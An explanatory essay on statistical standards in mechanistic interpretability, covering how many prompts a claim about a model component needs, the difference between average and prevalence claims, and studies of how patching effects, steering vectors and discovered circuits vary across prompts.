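# How many contexts a mechanistic claim about a language model needs

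## What a mechanistic claim says, and about which contexts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A language model writes by predicting one token after another, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Researchers often claim that some part of the model raises or lowers the probability of a particular next token. They often find such an effect on a single prompt, or on a batch of prompts built from one sentence pattern, and then describe the part in general terms, for example as the component that recalls locations.

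Whether the general description holds depends on which other texts the researcher tried, and how many. No published standard seems to settle either question. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found many variants and little consensus on method even for activation patching, the field's standard experiment. The experiments are established practice, but researchers still have to work out rules for how many texts they need, mostly from statistics. To do that, they first need to know what the claim asserts and which texts it covers.

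### From a context to a probability

The context is the text the model has read up to the point of prediction. The target token is the token whose probability the claim is about. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, gives the example "The Colosseum is in", where the target token is "Rome".

The model cuts the context into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately. Every head and every MLP adds its output to the vector at its position, so what comes out of the last layer is a running sum of contributions. The numbers that all these parts produce on a given text are the model's activations.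 From the final vector at the last token ("in"), the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, "Rome", "Italy" and "the", with logits 4, 3 and 2, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit of "Rome" drops to 3, its probability falls to 0.42. If the logit of "Rome" stays at 4 but the logit of "Italy" rises to 4, the probability of "Rome" still falls, to 0.47, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A component can therefore change the probability of "Rome" without changing the logit of "Rome".

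Researchers often measure the difference between two logits, such as those of a right and a wrong name, partly because it cancels out whatever makes the model expect a name at all (Nanda, 2023, *How to think about activation patching*). Nanda also warns that probabilities can mislead. An intervention that only destroys the evidence for "Rome" will raise the probability of "Paris" along with everything else, so he suggests comparing "Paris" with a third city such as "Berlin".

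Another useful score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which equals the target's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' logits. In the toy example, lowering the logit of "Rome" by 1 while leaving the other logits unchanged lowers its log-odds by 1, whatever its starting probability. The formulas below use log-odds for that reason.

### Removing a component, or replacing what it computes

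An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations while the model runs. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model.

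Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on a destination prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replaces one component's output with its saved output from the source run. If "Rome" becomes less likely and "Paris" more likely, that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating this for each component shows where that information is in the model.

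Write s(c) for the target's log-odds in context c when nobody interferes, and s′(c) for the same quantity under the intervention. The per-context effect is

d(c) = s′(c) − s(c).

If a head helps the model to say "Rome", removing it makes d(c) negative.

What a patching experiment can find depends on the source prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate where the model represents the language, and that patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate whatever selects the attribute to recall. A component that only signals that a place name comes next behaves the same way for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so swapping its output between those prompts shows nothing, though ablating it might show a lot. The unit to sample in patching is therefore a pair of prompts, and a list of destination prompts without their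 sources leaves out half of the experiment.

The direction of the replacement also matters. Noising, which replaces a component's activations in a good run with those from a corrupted run, tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse, and tests whether the good activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose the model needs two components together to answer "Rome". Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough on its own, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, and denoising one restores the answer.

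Real models contain something close to this second arrangement. When researchers ablate certain heads, backup heads later in the network partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study that put the compensation at about 0.7 of the lost contribution. An ablation would then show only the remaining 0.3, so d(c) measures the loss after compensation, which can be much smaller than the component's contribution.

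A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that the literature uses the word for many different things. Nanda asks whether a model that capitalises the first word of a sentence, using one neuron for words beginning with A, another for words beginning with B, and so on, has one circuit or 26. Any claim that "the same circuit" works across many contexts depends on the answer to that question.

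Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's output. To test it, researchers leave the circuit intact, replace the rest of the model's activations with those from corrupted prompts, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. A faithfulness score for a set of prompts is normally an average, so it can be high even if the circuit fails on some of them.

### Four claims from one experiment

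Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head, H, while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the log-odds of "Rome" fall. The researcher might report at least four different claims. The division below is a proposal, but the formulas are ordinary probability. P is the population of contexts that the claim is meant to cover.

| Claim about removing H | Formula | What supports it | What refutes it |
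|---|---|---|---|
| Single-context: it lowers the target's score here | d(c₀) < 0 | Running the experiment on c₀ | An effect on c₀ of zero or the opposite sign |
| Average: it lowers the score on average | E[d(c)] < 0, with c drawn from P | A sample from P whose mean lies clearly below zero | A sample whose mean lies clearly at or above zero |
| Prevalence: it lowers the score in most contexts | Pr[d(c) < 0] > 1/2, with c drawn from P | A sample from P in which clearly more than half of the effects are negative | A sample in which clearly half or fewer are negative |
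| Universal: it lowers the score in every context | d(c) < 0 for all c in P | A check of every context, or a proof from the model's weights | One context in P where the effect is zero or positive |

In practice, one would replace 0 with the smallest effect worth caring about, because removing almost any part of a network changes every logit slightly.

One run is enough to settle a single-context claim, because a model given the same tokens and the same intervention returns the same numbers, apart from rounding. There is no sampling error unless the patching uses randomly drawn source prompts or random noise. One run can also disprove the universal claim. If removing H raises the log-odds of "Rome" after "The Pantheon is in", and that sentence belongs to the population, the universal claim is false, however many other landmarks fit it. One run cannot establish anything about an average or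 a majority.

An average claim can be true when the corresponding prevalence claim is false, and vice versa, though people use the two interchangeably. Suppose removing H raises the log-odds of the target by 0.1 in 90 of 100 contexts and lowers them by 3 in the other 10. The mean change is −0.21, so H supports the target on average but opposes it in 90% of contexts. With the signs flipped, H supports the target in 90% of contexts but opposes it on average. If a paper reports only the mean, readers can't distinguish either case from a head that has the same small effect in every context.

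The only good way to prove a universal claim is to check every case, which requires a small enough population. Ameisen and colleagues did this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds numbers. They plotted the activity of internal units over all two-digit sums, so the plots describe the units completely within that domain. They also report making numerous mistakes when they labelled the same units using only examples from ordinary text. For instance, they thought one unit responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Under both descriptions the unit should respond to 36 + 59, but only under the mistaken one should it also respond to 37 + 58. Nobody can make such a plot for a population like "all English text", and finding no exceptions in a sample only limits how common they can be.

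The claim a researcher needs depends on the task. Someone debugging one wrong answer needs a claim about that single context, and testing thirty more prompts would add nothing. Nanda similarly distinguishes specific work, which explains a component on a chosen set of prompts, from general work, which would let someone predict its behaviour elsewhere. He thinks specific work could produce great debuggers, and that general work may be crucial for anything like a guarantee that a model will never do a particular thing.

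### Work that rests on one context

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a good test of how much a single context can show about a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of 30 million units called features. Few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name. Because the substitute is imperfect, they added correction terms for its errors on each prompt and fixed attention at the pattern the real model produced on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the graph shows which features influenced which others in producing the target token.

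The corrections and the frozen attention are specific to one prompt, so the graph is too. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features feed "Austin". There is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had identified on a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The question was whether the model ever works out the intermediate state internally, and one clean case is enough to show that it does.

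Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model didn't plan the rhyme in the other half or whether they failed to find the features. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe their graph as only "locally valid" and globally valid circuits as a distant goal for the field.

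In one small experiment, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, only features that each covered some of the prompts. Twelve contexts were therefore enough to refute, for any single feature, the universal claim "this is what makes the model say 'during'". They do not show that the model lacks a common mechanism, because several features together might form one, and the researchers often group related features by hand and treat the group as a unit. Whether the claim holds may therefore depend on the size of the component it names, so a researcher should fix the component, or the rule for grouping features, before looking at further prompts.

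### Naming the population first

The average and prevalence formulas both contain P, so neither has a value until we specify P. Suppose a head that seems to promote "Rome" does so by looking up where a landmark stands. If P covers every sentence of the form "The [landmark] is in" whose landmark stands in Rome, the head could be vital. It might hardly matter if P instead covers every context in which the model already gives "Rome" a probability above 0.1, or every position in a large text collection where "Rome" comes next, since many such texts will have mentioned Rome already and the model can copy the name. If P covers every position in the collection, the head's importance would almost vanish. All four choices of P are reasonable and all four results would be correct, but they would describe the head's role in different sets of contexts.

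Ameisen and colleagues give a good example of stating the population a claim covers. To measure how often their substitute model picks the same next token as the original, they sampled prompts and target tokens at random. They kept only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" ones. Their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model agreed with the original on half of these tokens. Because the filter is stated, readers can tell that this figure excludes tokens the original gets wrong and tokens it predicts with at least 80% confidence.

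Stating the population before sampling also removes the temptation to redefine it after seeing the results. Someone who has already seen the Pantheon sentence contradict the claim can decide that it was never an example of the behaviour, and no data can refute a claim whose scope changes this way. Stating the population takes little work, since it requires only a written rule that another person could apply to a new text and reach the same verdict on whether it belongs.

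Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results always depend on the particular distributions of prompts used and don't describe the model outside them. They advise using narrow variations while exploring, and confirming a proposed circuit on a wider set that varies everything it is supposed to respond to. Nanda's example of work that was too narrow is the circuit for completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The study covered only simple sentences of that type, and the same heads could be doing something quite different in other text. Nanda considers the research on induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, closer to general, because the researchers made predictions for repeated random tokens and also examined effects across the entire training distribution.

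Psychology had this argument half a century ago. In 1973 Herbert Clark published a critique of his colleagues' statistics under the title "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A typical experimenter would choose, say, twenty nouns and twenty verbs, time a group of people reading them, and test the difference against the variation between people. That test (its statistic goes by the name F1) treats the people as a random sample and the words as fixed, as though no other words were of interest. A significant F1 therefore supports the conclusion that other people would show the difference on those same forty words. The experimenters concluded that nouns differ from verbs. Clark's objection was that nothing in the analysis licensed this step, since another forty words might have given another answer. He wanted words treated as a sample as well. His practical remedy combined F1 with F2, the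 matching statistic computed across words:

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

This is always smaller than either statistic alone, so it reaches significance only if the effect is solid across people and across words.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases F1 or F2 used alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. At the usual 5% level, at least half of the experiments with no real effect would then appear to show one. They also found that min F′, Clark's remedy, is very conservative when words vary little, so it can miss real effects.

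The main reply was *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999), whose argument Schuurman (2011) sets out in seminar slides on the dispute. Clark's correction assumes that experimenters draw their words randomly and independently. But they often match the words in the two conditions for properties such as length and frequency, or counterbalance them so that every word appears in every condition across the experiment. Either practice greatly reduces the bias in F1. On this view, F1 is enough when the words are carefully matched, and experimenters should compute min F′ only when matching is impossible or doubtful.

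The reply holds for language models in one respect. A patching or ablation experiment is counterbalanced by construction, because each context serves as its own control, once with the intervention and once without. Baseline differences between sentences, such as "Rome" being more likely after one than after another, therefore drop out of d(c). But d(c) itself can still be large in one sentence and absent in the next, and a claim about contexts in general has to account for that variation. There are also no participants to average over. The one model always gives the same answer in a given context, so contexts are the only thing left to sample, and a study of five hand-picked sentences treats language as fixed in the way Clark complained about. That is fine if the contexts tested are the whole population, as they can be with two-digit sums.

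### More contexts are not more models

A reader told that "language models" recall locations with a certain kind of head may think the claim covers other models too. Trott (2025) discusses generalising across models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. His unit of sampling is the model instance, defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. He argues that interpretability researchers want general claims but haven't agreed on what a representative sample of models would be. In a footnote, he mentions particular prompts as another source of variation that would complicate matters.

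It is unclear what counts as "the same component" in different models, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes that components might correspond by function, by when they emerge in training, by their position in the network, by their relations to other components, or by the region of weight space they occupy. He tested two of these five criteria on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using four small open Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters), each trained with nine different seeds. The heads emerged at very similar points in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions were much less consistent. The claim that such heads appear early in training therefore generalised across these models better than any claim about which layer they are in.

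It is easier to compare a head across contexts than across models, because within one model head H is the same head whatever the text. Trott measured heads on ten English stories and reports that their behaviour was remarkably consistent from one story to the next. But a simple attention pattern is about the easiest case, and he notes that the pattern alone does not establish a head's function. A sample of contexts and a sample of models cannot substitute for each other, since running a thousand contexts through one Pythia model still tests only one model.

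### What has to be in the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly; each formula in the table above contains one. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim is about. Researchers need to specify it because mean ablation and patching from the Louvre can give different results for the same head. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, if the only experiment is patching between the Louvre and the Colosseum, a head that looks up the city and a head that passes on a city already looked up will produce the same result, so the claim should cover both explanations.

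They sort questions by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation goes along with the answer "Rome". The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing that activation changes the answer, typically on average over a set of prompts. The top rung covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular prompt under an intervention that nobody ran. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next one up. In a pilot study they graded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Since they graded claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", the figure is probably best read as a measure of loose wording.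 One of the patterns they list is that researchers take a finding from a single distribution of prompts and apply it more widely.

Single-prompt claims sit at the top of this ladder, yet the single-context claim was the easiest of the four to establish, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without H and observe d(c₀) directly. A doctor, by contrast, never sees the same patient both treated and untreated. "The model said Rome because of H" is a stronger claim. It concerns necessity, and depends on what one holds fixed, such as whether the backup heads can compensate for the loss of H. Joshi and colleagues are right that no single ablation can settle whether the claim is true.

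In full, a claim about the head might read: "Across all sentences of the form 'The [landmark] is in', for the landmarks on a published list, replacing H's output at the last token with its mean over those sentences lowers the log-odds of the correct city by 0.4 on average in this model. The data don't show whether H looks up the city or passes it on." This is much clumsier than "H recalls locations", but somebody else could test it. The 0.4 average (an invented figure) could still come from a drop of about 0.4 for every landmark, or from a drop of 4 for one in ten and no change for the rest.

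## How far effects vary from prompt to prompt

Several groups have measured how much an intervention's effects vary between prompts, mostly in small open models. The effects vary widely even among prompts built for a single task, though part of the reported variation comes from the researchers' shortcuts and scoring formulas.

### One connection, measured exactly

The cleanest figures come from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). They studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output into the input of a later component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as their standard test subject, has 32,491 edges. For each prompt, they patched every edge in turn from a corrupted version of the prompt and recorded how the model's output changed. That change is the edge's per-context effect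 d(c), except that they measured it as a difference in logits or probabilities instead of log-odds.

They did this for the John and Mary task, which the literature calls indirect object identification, and for the greater-than task. The greater-than task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half of its mean. An edge with an average effect of 1 would then typically have an effect between 0.5 and 1.5 on a given prompt. If the effects followed a bell curve, the effect would have the opposite sign on about 2% of prompts. Repeated runs agree, so this variation is not measurement error. All the prompts came from a generator for one narrow task, so a wider population would probably show more variation.

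The exact method needs two runs of the model per edge, or about 65,000 runs per prompt. Most researchers therefore use a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output begins to change as the activation does. This gives a straight-line estimate of the edge's effect. With EAP, the standard deviation across prompts often exceeded the mean. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean would show the opposite sign from its mean on about 16% of prompts.

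Much of the variation in a study that uses EAP may therefore come from the approximation rather than the model. A researcher with a claim about one head can avoid this problem by measuring the exact effect, which takes just two runs per context. The approximation is only worth using when searching through thousands of edges.

### Effects that reverse

The effects of some interventions change sign much more often than 2% of the time. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards a chosen behaviour, such as honesty. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. Each vector was the average difference, over 250 training questions, between the activations for an answer that shows the behaviour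 and those for an answer that doesn't. They then tested each vector on 500 other questions and measured how much it raised the desired answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

All seven ways of building the vectors had a positive effect on average across the 36 datasets. But on about a third of the individual questions, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. The average claim therefore held overall, but the prevalence claim, that the vector works on most questions, failed for the worst dataset.

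If the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on a third of questions, it will still work as intended on three randomly chosen questions about 30% of the time. A researcher who sees three successes in three tries has therefore learned very little about how often the vector works.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already named these reversals "anti-steerability" and traced some of them to the answer format. The effect depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the training questions used each equally often. So a test set where the desired answer is always A could give a very different reversal rate from a balanced one. These two biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

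The one-third figure comes from one model, one way of computing steering vectors, and only multiple-choice questions. Steering may also create activations the model would never produce itself, so the effect of removing an attention head may not reverse as often.

### Finding the same circuit again

When researchers look for a circuit automatically, they usually score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the edges with the highest averages. If the scores vary a lot, a slightly different dataset may produce a different list of edges. Méloux and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the two tasks above and a third, subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over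 several steps between the corrupted and the original prompt.

They measured how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number of edges in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14, they contain 26 different edges in total, so J is 14/26, or 0.54. This is lower than the share of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other, which is 70%.

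The researchers varied the data in three ways. For the bootstrap, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original one. Each new dataset repeats some prompts and on average leaves out about 37% of the originals. They also generated fresh datasets for the same tasks, and they paraphrased the prompts. The last column below is recalculated from their results for individual models. It covers only the five combinations of model and task that appear under all three conditions, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

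| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index, as published | Mean over the five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Fresh dataset for the same task | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.8 means they share about 89%.

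The bootstrap is supposed to imitate collecting new datasets of the same size, so the first two rows should roughly agree. But resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes of wording. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the result for fresh datasets, which also contain sampling noise.

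Their other results suggest that the comparison may not be like for like. On the indirect-object task, circuits from bootstrap resamples in Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. Resampling can't be the cause, because a circuit from the original dataset without resampling also differed from the model on 65%. The original prompts seem to have been harder for circuit discovery than the fresh ones. If there were also fewer of them, that alone would lower the overlap. The ranking in the table is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

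The index also depends on circuit size. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, the indirect-object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had only seven edges. The index falls to 0.75 if a second search replaces one of them and to 0.56 if it replaces two. The index also counts an edge that was barely included as much as the most important one. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a weighted index might reveal a stable core.

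They recommend that researchers report the overlap under at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They call the threshold tentative and want the field to discuss it. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, with an index of 1.00, and under most settings that circuit is a single edge. The other seven score between 0.33 and 0.69. A threshold that took circuit size into account would be more useful.

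For a claim about one component, a better measure is how often that component appears in the circuits found. Méloux and colleagues counted how often each edge appeared in 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which they found by varying both the data and the search settings. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared at least once, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most frequent, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%. A claim about that edge is much safer than a claim about the complete circuit from any one search.

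### Which variation is an artefact

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies three kinds of variation and describes only one of them as largely benign.

The paper that introduced CEAP attributes part of the change in circuits between prompt samples to the scoring method. EAP-IG scores an edge by multiplying the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, so a steep gradient counts for little where the activation hardly changes. For each task, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG. Some of the instability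 therefore came from the scoring method, but the researchers claim only to have reduced it.

They report more variation from rewording than the paraphrase figure of 0.799 would suggest. They looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped heavily within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

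The two studies are compatible, because Méloux and colleagues left agreement prompts out of their paraphrasing test and averaged scores over a dataset before choosing edges. If every dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averaged circuit can be stable even though the model uses it for none of those templates. Whether two circuits with different edges are different mechanisms is a separate question. Wu and colleagues also describe a case where they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

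Their dispute is about faithfulness scores on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a circuit can be faithful on average yet appear very unfaithful on some prompts. Wu and colleagues also found such prompts. On their scale, where 0 is perfect, one agreement prompt scored as high as 20, while most others from its template scored close to 0. It scored this high even when they searched for a circuit on that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts couldn't explain the score.

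They attribute the extreme scores to the formula, which divides by the strength of the full model's behaviour on the prompt, a number that can be close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This pattern held across templates, tasks and circuit sizes in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. This convincingly explains scores like 20, so a high score on one prompt is not enough to show that the circuit fails on that prompt.

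This doesn't affect the finding that the exact effects of edges vary by about half their mean, since nobody divided those effects by the model's behaviour on each prompt. If anything, Wu and colleagues support that finding, because they explain the bad scores partly by saying that the most important edges tend to contribute much more on prompts where the model's behaviour is strong than where it is weak.

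### Large components recur, but on every task

How much a circuit changes between prompts also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared a coarse division with a fine one. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks that included addition, indirect objects and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components, counting each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. They then listed the components they had kept on at least half of the prompts.

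In the median case, 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit were on that common list. When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block, the figure was 3.9%. Almost every neuron in one prompt's circuit was therefore absent from the circuits of most other prompts for the same task.

The high figure for large components is weak evidence that those components are specific to a task. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy the model lost on each task when they removed that task's common components, and again when they removed those of the other five tasks. On average, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those of the other tasks. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were common to all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks,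 which the model may need for almost anything it does.

A researcher who removes such a block will see the model's prediction of the target token get worse in context after context, and could easily conclude that the block is what recalls locations. Testing more contexts of the same type won't reveal the mistake. The remedy proposed here, which is not an established rule, is to include some contexts outside the claimed population, where the claim predicts little or no effect.

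The 88.6% also depends on a lenient definition of "common". If a component must appear in the circuit of every prompt, the mean falls to 38.5%. When Li and Subramani scored components with a second method, relevance patching, the contrast between components and neurons remained (78.4% against 4.5%), but the circuits differed. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the average of 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks under EAP-IG alone. Components can therefore rank as important across many prompts under one method but not under another.

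### Published circuits on unfamiliar prompts

By 2024, researchers had begun to look for prompts on which well-known circuits fail. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and, in a small attention-only model, a circuit that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. They ran each circuit alone, with activations from the corrupted prompt patched into the rest of the model, and compared its next-token probabilities with the full model's. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

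For the indirect-object circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst pair. For the Python circuit, it averaged 3.91 and reached 12.07. Many of the worst indirect-object prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. The dataset contained only eight objects, so this evidence is only suggestive. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In those cases, the high divergence came from the source of the patched activations rather than the prompt under study.

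The greater-than circuit did much better. Its divergence averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31, and even in the ten worst pairs its most likely answer matched the full model's. The other two results come from a harder test than the circuits' discoverers intended. The original datasets paired each prompt with a similar corrupted one, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined prompts and corrupted prompts freely, so the place and the object could change along with the names.

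They also calculated how many samples are needed to bound the rate of rare failures. With 59 independent samples, one can be 95% confident that the largest divergence seen exceeds the divergence in at least 95% of the population. They suggested counting their million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, since each prompt appears in a thousand pairs.

The indirect-object circuit had another weakness that prompts from the original template could not have revealed, however many were used. Its discoverers said that it lists the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. In one variant, they inserted "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so that both names occur twice. In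 a second, Mary's name occurs three times. They generated 200 prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on the new prompts but still gave Mary the higher probability. The circuit alone should have failed on them, but it still gave the right answer with almost as much confidence as before.

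Nainani and colleagues traced this to the faithfulness test, which disables the paths the model would use to detect that "Mary" occurs twice. The circuit can still detect that John is repeated, so it suppresses John and answers correctly for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model. In the original template only John's name is repeated, so the fault doesn't appear. The faithfulness of 0.90 measured on that template was accurate, but it did not predict the 2.59 measured on a slightly longer one.

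In the same study, the circuits found on the new prompts contained all 26 components and all 110 edges of the old circuit. The first variant's circuit had 10 additional edges and the second's had 20, giving overlaps of 92% and 85%. So a claim that these heads take part in the task held on the new prompts, even though the claim about the procedure they carry out did not.

The order of the names also mattered. With both names repeated, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. Someone who wrote every test sentence with Mary first would have considerably overestimated the model's preference.

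### When one kind of prompt dominates the dataset

A study can use thousands of prompts that are all of one kind. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) is about how language models resolve conflicts between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the context. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model completes with either "Apple" or "Google". GPT-2 small usually repeated the false statement. In two attention heads, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last token to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

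Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and confirmed most of the main findings for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Ortu and colleagues had stated that the model answered correctly on every prompt before the false statement was added, but GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The prompts therefore came from a different population than the one stated. The main result still held after proper filtering, which left 6,098 prompts. On these, the intervention on the two heads raised the factual share from 5% to 46%.

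The effect did not hold equally well across topics. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original 10,000 prompts by topic with an automatic classifier. Two of the 26 topics, vehicles and computers, supplied more than half of the prompts. After the intervention, factual answers outnumbered false ones only in those two topics and telecommunications. In the other 23, the model still mostly repeated the false statement.

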